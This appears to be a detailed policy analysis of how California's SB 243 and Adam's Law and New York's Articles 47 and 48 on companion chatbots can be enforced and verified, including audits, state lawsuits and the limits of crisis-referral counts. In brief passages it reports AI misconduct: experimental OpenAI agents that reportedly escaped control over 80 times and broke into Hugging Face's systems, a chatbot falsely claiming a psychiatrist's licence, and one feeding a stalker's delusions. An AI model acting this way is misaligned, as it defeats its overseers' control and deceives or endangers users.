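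A false referral count would be hard to detect because the operator holds the logs. The most likely way to discover it is through a lawsuit over a missed referral, in which the family could ask for the operator's total number of referrals and compare it with the published figure. Even then, the family would mainly gain evidence that the operator is unreliable, and somebody else would have to take action over the false report.

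### Could California's prosecutors enforce SB 243?

SB 243 has no civil penalties of its own, as lawyers writing in the Daily Journal noted, but California's Unfair Competition Law could probably supply them. Its ban on "unlawful" business practices lets a court treat a breach of almost any other law as unfair competition. The attorney general, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without an injured client, seeking a court order and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

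SB 243 provides for private suits, but prosecutors can probably also enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law. SB 243 states that its remedies are "cumulative" to those under other law, and the Unfair Competition Law adds its own remedies unless a statute expressly says otherwise. An operator could object that the legislature chose to leave prosecutors out of SB 243, since Adam's Law lets them seek penalties. That objection looks weak, although no court appears to have tested it.

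Suits by prosecutors would make outside tests much more useful. A researcher who records a chatbot failing to make a referral can't sue, but could give the recording to a prosecutor, who doesn't need to prove an injury. A prosecutor could also challenge a false referral count, or a published crisis protocol that the company's chatbot doesn't follow, as unlawful or fraudulent.

Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property, which excludes many people harmed by a chatbot. In April 2026, a woman who alleged that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions brought claims under the law, as well as for negligence and defective design, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

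In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI because its experimental agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which involves SB 243.

The case does show what a state can learn before it sues. Bonta's office sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena in October, and according to the complaint, OpenAI told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A family with a complaint about a chatbot has no comparable power. But Bonta also wrote that OpenAI's lack of transparency left the full extent of its violations unknown, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging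 Face Hack* (2026). A subpoena produces only what the company kept and investigators thought to request.

### New York's attorney general

Attorney General Letitia James would have less to prove under Article 47 than an injured Californian does under SB 243. Her office would have to show that the product is an AI companion under the law and that the operator broke a rule for users in New York, but it would not have to show that anyone was harmed. A case about reminders would be easier to prove than one about crisis referrals, where the operator could defend its detection efforts as reasonable.

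Some published accounts understate how strict New York's enforcement is. The National Law Review's January commentary describes cease-and-desist letters, a chance for operators to correct a violation, and penalties of $1,000, but the enacted law allows penalties of up to $15,000 per day. The commentary also lists duties about financial harm and human emotion that were in the March 2025 bill but not the final law, so its description of a chance to correct violations may also come from an old draft.

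The larger difficulty is finding a violation. Without reports from operators, James's office depends on complaints, journalists, private lawsuits and its own checks. Mondaq's *State "Companion Bot" Laws* notes that the office can investigate operators, and Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny* advises chatbot companies to prepare for subpoenas and similar demands. But investigators usually want some reason to suspect a company before they send such demands.

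States began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 wrongful-death suit over a child's death, according to CoastTV's *Attorney General Jennings joins coalition seeking protections in Character.AI bankruptcy case*, and they then identified possible violations of consumer-protection and privacy laws. A broken reminder is unlikely to lead to a similar suit and investigation. The cheapest alternative would be for James's office to run its own test accounts. Six hours of chat without a notice would justify a subpoena for the operator's logs, which would show whether real users in New York had received the notices. Evidence from those users would also answer any objection that an investigator's account isn't for "personal use".

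News coverage and law firms' guides from 2026 discuss many state actions against chatbot companies, but none under Article 47. An unannounced investigation could be under way. Operators may also be complying, or nobody may have checked.

James has taken part in the Character.AI bankruptcy, but on other grounds. In October she warned that the company could sell children's "most private thoughts" to the highest bidder, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The states were then negotiating a settlement over claims that chatbots had impersonated medical professionals and exposed children to sexualised and abusive interactions. They also wanted any buyer to improve the product's safety features, which gives New York a chance to demand display logs for the product's reminders without suing under Article 47.

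### What other states have used

States without a companion-chatbot law to enforce have relied mainly on consumer-protection statutes, which prohibit misleading the public. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), by lawyers at O'Melveny, calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. Kentucky alleges that the company told parents and children its service was safe, although children could easily get around its age limits and content filters. It also accuses the company of failing to disclose that its chatbots might assure children they were real. Kentucky is suing under consumer-protection and state privacy law, and it seeks a permanent court order, civil penalties and the company's profits.

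Much of Kentucky's evidence concerns individual children. The complaint describes a girl who mentioned more than 50 times that she wanted to kill herself, without the company notifying her parents or trying to connect her with help. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a blog that quotes the states' filing in the bankruptcy case, reports that the complaint also uses the company's own account records, which showed more than 21.6 million US accounts.

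If the account of the girl is accurate, the chatbot missed dozens of chances to refer her to crisis services. Under Article 47, a state could present those messages as direct evidence of a failed protocol. Kentucky instead has to connect them to something misleading or unfair in how the company sold its product. A company that promised less about safety would be harder to sue on this theory, even if its chatbot behaved just as badly.

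Pennsylvania used a different kind of law in May, when it sued Character.AI for practising medicine without a licence. Mondaq's *Pennsylvania Sues Character.ai Over Chatbot That Posed As Licensed Psychiatrist* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that a character called Emilie, when asked, claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false number. The state could gather this evidence without the company's internal records, because anyone could have asked Emilie the same question.

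Character.AI responded that prominent disclaimers in every chat tell users they aren't talking to a real person, so nobody could reasonably rely on what a character claims. AI disclosures can therefore protect operators in court, which gives companies a reason to display them and keep proof that they did. So an operator facing a suit like Pennsylvania's might volunteer display logs, which neither companion-chatbot law requires.

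OpenAI became the states' main target later in the year. Florida sued it in June. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General's office claimed personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and made every other allegation "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for things a plaintiff believes but hasn't confirmed first-hand. The state could still cite some conversations, including chat logs connected to a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to State AG Report.

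On 14 October, eight more states each sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They also claim that ChatGPT is a public nuisance. Nebraska also brings claims under its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*.

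Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that these suits draw on OpenAI's public claims about safety and on the wrongful-death cases that families had already filed. Some states may have more to draw on, because a coalition of attorneys general had requested information from OpenAI on a wide range of topics by June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). It isn't clear which of the eight belonged to the coalition or what OpenAI handed over.

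The states want penalties, changes to how ChatGPT works, and a ban on OpenAI developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values. Reminders have come up mainly in OpenAI's defence. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, listed break reminders among the safeguards the company would keep improving, along with parental controls and age-based protections. If OpenAI repeats that in court, the states can ask for records of how often ChatGPT showed those reminders, and to whom.

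## Autumn 2026: California brings back audits and New York adds new rules

Two laws signed in autumn 2026 change what outsiders can learn about chatbot operators. Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September, restores the independent audit that lawmakers cut from SB 243 a year earlier. It also removes California's three-hour reminder. Article 48, which Hochul signed on 28 October, gives New York more enforcement powers over chatbots used by minors and keeps the Article 47 reminders.

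### What replaces the three-hour reminder

The final text of Adam's Law, published by the California Legislature, has two main parts. The first rewrites Section 22602 of SB 243 and drops all its requirements for known minors: the AI disclosure, the three-hour reminder with its suggestion to take a break, and the measures against sexually explicit content. The duties toward users of all ages and the yearly report remain. The second part adds a chapter on children's safety, which treats anyone under 18 as a child.

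An operator that lets children use its chatbot must set limits that only a parent can change. A child can use the chatbot for one hour continuously and two hours a day in total. Push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations are off, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17. If no parent's account is linked to the child's, the settings stay as they are. The operator must also tell the child, in language suited to a child, that they are dealing with an AI system, and this notice must be "reinforced periodically during extended interactions". A separate clause requires "usage reminders" but gives no interval.

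The new time limits are much easier to test than the old three-hour reminder, which took more than six hours of chat to see twice. A tester can check both limits in a little over two hours by chatting until the app stops at the one-hour mark, starting again, and seeing whether it stops for the day after the second hour. Sixty hours of work would allow nearly 30 such runs.

It should also be easier to prove that an operator knew a user's age. From January 2027, operators must determine ages through the signal that AB 1043 requires phones and app stores to send, use another method set out in state law, or apply the children's protections to everyone. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a company that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age range on every platform where its app runs, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. A tester could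 set up a phone with a child's age range and know what age information the operator received.

Adam's Law leaves some of the old ambiguity in place. It does not define a "single continuous usage session", so a child might close the app after 59 minutes, reopen it and get another hour. The daily limit caps the child's total time, but the law doesn't define a day either. If a day means a calendar date, a child could chat from 10 p.m. until 2 a.m. with a short pause each hour and stay within the limit on both dates.

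The AI notice has become harder to check because "periodically" doesn't specify an interval. An operator could argue that a session capped at one hour is never "extended", so it owes a repeated notice only to children whose parents have lifted the cap. A court would probably reject that argument, since it would leave most children without the repeated notice. But a tester who saw no second notice within the hour would have trouble calling that a violation.

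The vaguer wording survived partly because the two laws overlapped. TechNet complained that SB 243's three-hour rule and the new bill's "periodic" one covered "identical ground with different standards", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The committee's staff suggested aligning the two, and the legislature did so by deleting the three-hour rule and keeping the "periodic" one.

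The trade probably benefits most children, since ending a chat after an hour interrupts them more than showing a message after three hours, but it makes the AI disclosure itself harder to verify.

TechNet also argued, correctly, that SB 243 was too new for anyone to judge whether it worked. But waiting for the first company reports would not have helped anyone judge the reminders, because those reports contain no figures on them.

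### The gap in the first half of 2027

The deletion has no delayed start date, so it takes effect with the rest of Adam's Law on 1 January 2027. The sections containing the replacements take effect on 1 July 2027. For the 181 days in between, neither chapter requires an operator to give a known minor any reminder.

| For a user the operator knows is a minor | Until 31 December 2026 | 1 January to 30 June 2027 | From 1 July 2027 |
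|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosure | Always | Only where a reasonable person would be misled | Always |
| Repeated notice | At least every three hours | None | "Periodically" |
| Suggestion to take a break | At least every three hours | None | "Usage reminders", with no interval |
| Default time limits | None | None | One hour per session, two hours per day |
| Crisis referral | Yes | Yes | Yes, with extra steps for an imminent threat |

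No other part of the law fills the gap. The duty to determine users' ages starts in January, and an operator may meet it by giving every user the children's protections. But those protections come from the sections that start in July, so there are none to apply until then.

If a 15-year-old in Los Angeles gives her true age and chats from 4 p.m. to 11 p.m. on 30 December 2026, the operator must send her two reminders. If she does the same on 2 January 2027, it doesn't have to send any. For a teenager in Buffalo chatting during the same hours, the operator must send an opening notice and two reminders on both days, because New York's rule hasn't changed. Operators may well keep sending reminders in California, but if a tester in Los Angeles gets none in March, that won't violate these rules.

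The gap looks like an oversight. The committee analyses contain no argument for a six-month pause. *A Victory for Children*, a press release that Senator Steve Padilla's office issued when the bill passed, presents the bill as going further than SB 243 and doesn't mention the deletion. The legislature could still close the gap with an urgency bill, which takes effect as soon as the governor signs it.

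SB 300, another of Padilla's bills, would have amended the same section and kept the three-hour reminder word for word. Both bills cleared their last committee without amendments on 13 August, according to the Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing* (2026). But SB 300 went to the inactive file on 30 August, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026), the day before the Senate gave Adam's Law its final approval.

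The deletion could also weaken claims about reminders missed in 2026. California courts generally hold that a right created only by statute ends if the legislature repeals it before final judgment, unless the legislature preserves existing claims. Adam's Law has no clause that plainly preserves them. A plaintiff could reply that lawmakers replaced the duty rather than abolishing it and left SB 243's right to sue untouched, but the six-month gap makes that argument harder to sustain.

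### What the audits cover

The audits are the most important addition for verification. Operators must have chatbots already on the market audited by 1 January 2029, and chatbots launched after that date audited before release. They must repeat the audit every two years and get an extra one before releasing a major change that their own risk assessment shows would make the product riskier for children. One audit can cover a group of similar chatbots.

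The auditor can see "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit. The operator may require the auditor to read it on the operator's premises and may restrict note-taking, but must keep the documentation for as long as the chatbot is deployed, plus five years. This retention requirement is the first provision in either state that might lead operators to keep records of the notices they displayed. Operators must retain display logs if the auditor asks for them, but not if the auditor is satisfied with a policy document and an interview.

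The auditor's report must describe whether the operator "established and adhered to" policies for complying with the law, list any material deviations, and include documentation of the tests that showed whether its safeguards work. It doesn't have to include a rate, such as the share of required notices that appeared on screen, so its usefulness depends largely on how thorough the auditor chooses to be. Adam's Law also sets no threshold. If an operator's logs show that it displayed 9,400 of 10,000 required notices, one auditor might report the 600 failures as a material deviation, and another might treat 94 percent as evidence that the policy works.

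Few people will read the full report. The operator must send the attorney general a summary within 30 business days and post a "high-level summary" on its website within 90 days. The attorney general can demand the full report "for cause", with redactions for trade secrets and privacy. The attorney general must keep it confidential but can use it in enforcement. The legislature said this secrecy protects companies' proprietary information. This is somewhat circular, because the attorney general needs cause to demand the full report but will often have only the operator's summary to base it on.

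The audits also leave out a large part of what SB 243 requires, because they test compliance only with the children's chapter. Auditors will examine how an app responds to a suicidal 15-year-old, but they have no duty to check its responses to suicidal adults, its AI disclosure to adults, or its yearly referral count.

Until 2032, operators with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year are exempt. OpenAI, Google and Meta are above that threshold, but most specialist companion apps are probably far below it. Those apps seem to need auditing most, since in MIRROR-Eval they referred suicidal users to help far less often than general chatbots did. Audits cost small companies proportionately more, as the startup group American Innovators Network argued, but revenue is a poor measure of how many children are at risk. Character.AI alone had over 2 million accounts registered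 to minors, KALW reported.

The audit requirement also exempts operators of any size that bar children. These operators only have to publish a high-level description of how they determine ages. Prosecutors can sue them for breaking the age rules, but no outside auditor has to check whether they keep children out, and a child who gets in will be using a chatbot without the children's protections.

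### How the bill's audits shrank

Adam's Law grew out of Newsom's 2025 veto of AB 1064, when he promised to work on another bill. Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on children's chatbots. Child-safety groups criticized the measure's content and how the two organisations had pursued it, and the organisations put it on hold. Padilla's bill and a parallel Assembly bill then built on the measure's framework.

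The version of 25 June 2026 would have given outsiders much more to work with.

| | 25 June version | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year | Every two years, and before changes that raise the risk |
| First audits | From 180 days after the attorney general adopts rules, due by 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Who sets the audit rules | The attorney general | The legislature, in Adam's Law and AB 1405 |
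| Smaller operators | Included | Exempt until 2032 |
| Attorney general receives | Every full report | Summaries, and full reports for cause |
| Researchers receive | Audit reports under confidentiality agreements, and anonymised data | Nothing |
| The public receives | A yearly state report on all the audits | Each operator's own summary |

If the attorney general had adopted the rules on the last permitted day, the first audits would have begun in mid-2028, and a large operator would have gone through about four by the end of 2031. Under the enacted schedule, it will probably go through two.

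The yearly state report may be the greater loss. It would have summarised every audit and given combined figures on compliance rates and common failures, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). A parent could have read it to learn whether missed notices were rare or routine across the industry. The committee gave no dollar figures, but it expected "major" annual state costs to produce the report and significant one-time costs to write the audit rules, so cost is one plausible reason for the cuts.

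The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies opposed the audits, arguing that those required under European law were expensive and had led to a continuous loop of auditing. They also wanted the legislature, not the attorney general, to decide what role audits should play. TechNet objected that outside audits would expose sensitive technical information and would not necessarily make products safer than good internal testing does. It added that lawmakers had removed the audits from SB 243 in 2025 "following industry engagement". That is the clearest explanation yet given for the removal, although TechNet has a reason to claim credit for it.

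Supporters answered that companies profiting from children should have to show somebody outside the company that their products are safe. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy praised the plan to have the attorney general write auditing standards. Forty-two state attorneys general had asked AI companies in December 2025 to accept audits that regulators could review. They also wanted academics to be able to test systems before release and publish the results without a company's approval. Adam's Law does not give academics that right.

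Industry asked for the slower schedule, and Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that wanted the bill extended to adults, also recommended audits every two years. A longer interval could allow more careful audits, but chatbots change quickly. Kirgis and colleagues found that one model's behaviour had reversed within two months, so a report from January 2029 may no longer describe the product accurately by that summer. The extra audit before a risky change helps only if the operator identifies the risk in its own assessment.

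Lawmakers also softened the penalties for missed notices by dropping the spring version's rule that each missed AI notice to a child was a separate violation. The Chamber's coalition had objected to that rule. Courts will have to decide how to count violations, as they will under SB 243.

### Who can be an auditor

Adam's Law contains two versions of its audit section, and a separate bill, AB 1405, determines which one applies. Newsom signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, the day before he signed Adam's Law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and takes effect on 1 January 2027, which meets the condition for the second version.

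The version that no longer applies required auditors to be independent and competent, and it barred operators from making auditors' pay depend on the result. The lead auditor had to certify the results under penalty of perjury.

The second version omits these rules for auditors, apparently because AB 1405 was meant to supply them. AB 1405 has no equivalent to the perjury clause, but it is stricter in several respects. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors may not evaluate systems they helped to build, negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or assign anyone who held a relevant job there in the past 12 months. An earlier draft also barred them from joining the company for a year after the audit. Their reports must disclose gaps in the evidence or access they had, so readers could learn whether the auditor saw the notice logs. Licensed accountants can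 follow their own professional standards instead.

The dates are a bigger problem, because AB 1405's independence rules might not bind the people who carry out the first audits. The rules apply to registered auditors. The state has until 1 January 2029 to open the registry, and auditors don't have to register until that day. The first audits of existing chatbots are due by the same day, so auditors will have to do the work in 2027 and 2028. Adam's Law still requires an "independent third-party auditor", and a court would probably find that an operator's former safety contractor doesn't qualify, but it would have only that phrase to go on. The state could avoid the problem by opening the registry early.

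*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (Ramos) reports that Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state cannot expect industry to "simply grade its own homework". For the first audits, operators will still choose and pay their auditors before the state's rules for auditors apply.

### A narrower right to sue

Adam's Law lets a child, or a parent acting for the child, sue over harm caused by violations of certain requirements, including those for the crisis protocol, time limits, the AI notice and measures against harmful content. A family can't sue an operator for skipping an audit, failing to determine users' ages or publishing a misleading safety policy.

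SB 243 lets an injured person collect $1,000 per violation without proving a financial loss. Adam's Law requires "actual harm" and allows only actual damages plus attorney's fees. Financial harm must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. The June version also allowed punitive damages, but the signed law does not mention them.

A 14-year-old whose app ignores the one-hour limit might chat until 3 a.m. and miss school. If she lost only a night's sleep, she would have no claim under Adam's Law. If her parents spent $800 on counselling, they still couldn't sue unless her distress was serious, but if they spent $1,200, they could sue for the money. These thresholds prevent trivial lawsuits, which were one of the industry's main complaints about SB 243. They also mean that families will rarely be able to use a lawsuit to find out whether an operator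 enforces its limits.

A child can probably still sue under SB 243 over a missed crisis referral, because that law still requires the referral. TechNet complained about this overlap, warning that a single conversation could open three routes to court.

Prosecutors have a stronger position than families. For each violation, the attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys can seek as much as $5,000 per affected child if the operator was negligent and $15,000 if it acted intentionally, without showing that anyone was harmed. If the 600 missed notices in the earlier example involved 600 different children, a negligent operator could owe up to $3 million. The 2025 law, SB 243, set no penalties of its own for prosecutors to seek, which left open whether they could seek any. The new penalties settle that question for children's accounts.

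Families also gain some protection for evidence. From July 2027, an operator that knows a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of its chatbot must preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. It must do the same after alerting a parent to an imminent threat. The rule doesn't cover notice logs. It is weakest when an operator never notices the danger or hears what happened, because it then doesn't require the operator to save anything.

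By January 2028 the attorney general must also open a public site for complaints about companion chatbots. Operators must have their own reporting channel six months earlier. The spring version of the bill would have let the public read summaries of reports made to the operator, which might have revealed a pattern of missing notices. The final law only lets people submit reports.

### What Article 48 adds in New York

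New York's Article 48 instead bans certain chatbot features for minors from 1 January 2027. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the New York bill built on the language of AB 1064, which Newsom vetoed, and two California children's groups said they would support Adam's Law if it borrowed from New York's version.

Article 48's main additions for verification are state rulemaking, a public complaint site and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It does not require audits or company reports.

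Rulemaking could help most, because regulators can define terms that legislators left vague. Article 47 has no rulemaking provision, which is partly why it is unclear when an interaction stops "continuing". Rules under Article 48 would apply only to that article's bans, so they could not settle that question directly. But they could specify what evidence an operator needs to show that it handles minors' accounts correctly, and an operator that keeps those records for Article 48 would find it harder to claim that it has none for Article 47.

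At $25,000 each, 219 violations of Article 48 would match the maximum penalty for a year-long violation of Article 47, about $5.5 million. If a court counted each affected minor as a separate violation, a popular app could exceed that amount within hours. The $25,000 penalty does not apply to a missing three-hour reminder, which still falls under Article 47.

A complaint site costs little and gives parents somewhere to send a screenshot. It will work best for violations people can see, such as a chatbot behaving in a banned way toward a child. Few people will report a missing notice if they didn't know they were owed one.

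### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City has already tried mandatory audits of AI products. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or screens job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

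The audit centres on a defined calculation, in which the auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no passing ratio, but readers can compare one employer's ratio with another's.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports (4.6 percent) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3 percent). The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no posted audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be ignoring its duty,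 and someone looking at the website can't tell which.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the city's law on hiring tools. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two complaints in about two years. When the auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, three-quarters went to the wrong place.

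Adam's Law should do better than Local Law 144 at getting audits done. It applies to a small number of very large companies, whose revenue is often public, rather than to thousands of employers. These companies must send their summaries to the attorney general as well as post them, so the office can notice when one is missing. The penalties are also much larger than Local Law 144's $500 to $1,500 per violation.

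But California, like New York City, has no official list of which operators owe an audit, and that made the New York City results very hard to interpret. If a companion app has no summary on its website in the spring of 2029, the company may earn less than $500 million, bar children, believe that its product isn't a companion chatbot, or be breaking the law. The attorney general could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing a list of the operators that have filed summaries, which Adam's Law neither requires nor forbids.

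The posted summaries may also be less useful than those in New York City, where employers must publish numbers to comply with Local Law 144. Operators can comply with Adam's Law by publishing a few paragraphs about their policies, and parents who read them may not learn how often the required notices appeared.

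## From July 2027: what a yearly count of crisis referrals can reveal

From July 2027, eighteen months before the first audits under Adam's Law are due, California operators must send the Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly count of crisis referrals, along with descriptions of two sets of protocols. Two operators can report almost the same count even when one misses six times as many suicidal conversations as the other, so the count does not reliably measure how well an operator protects people in danger.

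### What the reports leave out

The California Legislature limited the reports to the count and the protocol descriptions. They therefore leave out any error rates for the system that determines who sees a hotline, the total numbers of users and conversations, and the two figures dropped from the bill in September 2025. An operator might try to include a detection rate in its protocol description, arguing that testing is part of the protocol, but nobody can require it to. The limit applies only to the report, so an operator can publish the missing figures on its own website.

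Because the first count covers 2026, operators should have been counting since January of that year. An operator that started late could estimate the counts for the missing months, and SB 243 doesn't require it to label them as estimates. The law also sets no deadline for the Office to post anything. The Office must post "data from a report", which includes the count but may not include the protocol descriptions.

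### How two very different operators can report the same count

The count depends on five quantities:

referrals = N × [p × d + (1 − p) × f] × r

- N is the number of conversations in the year.
- p is the share of conversations in which the user expresses suicidal thoughts.
- d is the detection rate, the share of those conversations that the operator's system flags.
- f is the false alarm rate, the share of all other conversations that the system flags by mistake.
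- r is the share of flags that produce a referral.

Suppose two operators each host 10 million conversations a year, and users express suicidal thoughts in 0.5 percent of them. Each operator then has 50,000 such conversations and 9,950,000 others. Every flag produces one referral, so r is 1. Operator A has a good detection system and Operator B has a poor one.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
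| Detection rate | 90% | 40% |
| False alarm rate | 0.1% | 0.35% |
| Referrals in suicidal conversations | 45,000 | 20,000 |
| Referrals in other conversations | 9,950 | 34,825 |
| Referral count reported | 54,950 | 54,825 |
| Suicidal conversations missed | 5,000 | 30,000 |

The counts differ by 125. Operator B's system gives 25,000 fewer referrals to people who express suicidal thoughts, but its higher false alarm rate adds 24,875 referrals. The rate is only a quarter of a percentage point higher, but it adds that many because conversations without suicidal expressions outnumber the others by 199 to 1.

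If the reports also gave the number of conversations, readers could compare a large operator with a small one. Readers would still have one equation with four unknowns, though, and could not tell these two operators apart, because both issue about 55 referrals per 10,000 conversations.

Real systems may produce more false alarms than either operator's system in the example. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of them. They used a language model to screen conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, then had clinicians label a random sample of 600 without seeing the model's results. The model wrongly flagged 5 of the 594 conversations that the clinicians considered free of such content, a false alarm rate of 0.84 percent. This model checked conversations afterwards and did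 not trigger live referrals. But if Operator A's live system made false alarms at that rate, its count would rise from 54,950 to about 129,000 with no increase in the number of suicidal users shown a hotline.

### Why a rise or fall is just as hard to read

Comparing one operator's counts from year to year avoids some of these problems, because its methods may stay the same. But the count can still change for several reasons. If Operator B reports about 65,000 referrals the next year, up from 54,825, any one of the following changes would be enough to cause the increase.

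| What changed at Operator B | New count | Suicidal conversations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations grew from 10 million to 11.8 million | about 64,700 | 35,400 |
| The share with suicidal expressions rose from 0.5% to 0.75% | about 64,700 | 45,000 |
| The detection rate rose from 40% to 60% | about 64,800 | 20,000 |
| The false alarm rate rose from 0.35% to 0.45% | about 64,800 | 30,000 |

Only the better detection rate is good news. The growth in conversations may be neutral, but a higher suicidal share could mean that the app is attracting people in greater distress or making its users more distressed. A fall in the count would be no easier to interpret. Operator B's count would drop to about 37,400 if it halved its false alarm rate, and to about 37,300 if its detection system nearly failed and caught only 5 percent of suicidal conversations.

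*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in public databases of AI incidents. A raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how widely people use the system, and how often each use causes harm. To separate these factors, the paper estimates the trend in harm and the trend in use, then compares the two. If harm grows faster than use, the system is getting more dangerous for each person who uses it.

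In their own test case, they searched one database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, representing two cases, and 12 for 2025, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 entries concerned individuals, so almost all the increase came from the other six: three safety tests and three broader accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company's decision to publish an estimate can therefore make a problem appear to grow sharply. Something similar could happen in California if an operator changed what it logged as a referral.

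Mengesha and colleagues call a trend unclassifiable when they can't estimate harm or use well enough. For most companion apps, readers of California's reports would have to do the same unless they could find reliable usage figures elsewhere.

### What counts as one referral

SB 243 requires operators to report "the number of times" they issued a referral notification, which is a count of messages rather than people or conversations. The total therefore depends on how often an operator shows the hotline. If flagged conversations contained an average of four flagged messages, Operator A would report 54,950 referrals if it showed the hotline once per conversation and 219,800 if it showed it after every flagged message. (In the second case, r in the formula would be 4, an average number of referrals per flag rather than a share.) A single user who returns in distress every night could account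 for hundreds of referrals in a year.

It is also unclear what counts as a "notification". Anthropic explains in its help pages that Claude may display crisis resources in a banner or in its replies. An operator can easily count banners because the software triggers them, but has to search the chatbot's replies to count the hotline numbers it gives in its own words.

Excluding those replies could remove many genuine referrals from the count. In the Ash audit, clinicians found 80 conversations with suicidal or self-harm content that the app's safety classifier had missed. The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them anyway. An operator that counted only referrals triggered by its classifier would have reported none of the 77.

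Other referrals go by design to people who aren't in danger. According to Anthropic's published protocol, its banner also appears when someone asks how to help a friend in distress or writes fiction centred on suicide. This seems sensible, since someone who says they are asking for a friend may be asking for themselves. But SB 243 requires a count only of referrals issued "pursuant to" its own rule, which applies when a user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. Two operators with the same banner could therefore differ on whether to count fiction writers and worried friends.

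The statute doesn't limit the count to referrals shown in California either. Californians are roughly 12 percent of the US population, so if Operator A's users were spread evenly across the country, it could defensibly report either 54,950 referrals nationwide or about 6,600 in California. If Operator A reported its national count and an identical operator reported only its California count, a reader comparing them would think Operator A had about eight times as many users in crisis.

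### What the count can expose

The count still has some use, because a popular app that reported no referrals in a year would deserve an investigation whatever the explanation. Under the formula, an operator with users can report zero only if its system never flags anyone or never acts on a flag, or if the operator counts referrals in a way that excludes everything it shows users.

A very low count is also informative, because false alarms can only add to the total. Suppose an operator with 10 million conversations reports 2,000 referrals. If users were suicidal in 50,000 of those conversations, the operator gave a referral in at most 4 percent of them, even if none of the referrals were false alarms. If the estimate of 50,000 is too high and the true number is 5,000, the limit rises to 40 percent, and most of those conversations still included no referral.

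A high count proves little, because false alarms could make up almost all of it, but a low count can be damaging evidence. Outside tests could strengthen the case against an operator with a low count. The companion apps tested in MIRROR-Eval gave a referral in only 5.4 percent of conversations involving passive suicidal thoughts, and a low count from the same apps would suggest that real users don't get referrals any more often.

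A sudden change in the count from one year to the next would at least give journalists or legislators reason to ask the operator about it, although SB 243 does not require an answer. If the count fell from 55,000 to 9,000 while the app's audience held steady, for example, the operator should be able to say what it changed.

The report also puts the operator's claims on record. If an operator has reported 54,950 referrals and described how its detection works, a family suing over a missed referral can check both against the operator's logs, provided the operator has kept the data from which it calculated the count. An operator that told the state it scans every message would also find it awkward to tell a court that it scans only some of them.

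### The duty to use "evidence-based methods"

SB 243 requires operators to measure suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods," which might have made the counts more comparable, but lawyers writing in the Daily Journal pointed out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. The legislature added this duty in the same amendments that deleted the count of suicidal ideation detected in users, so operators must measure suicidal ideation but can't include the result in their reports.

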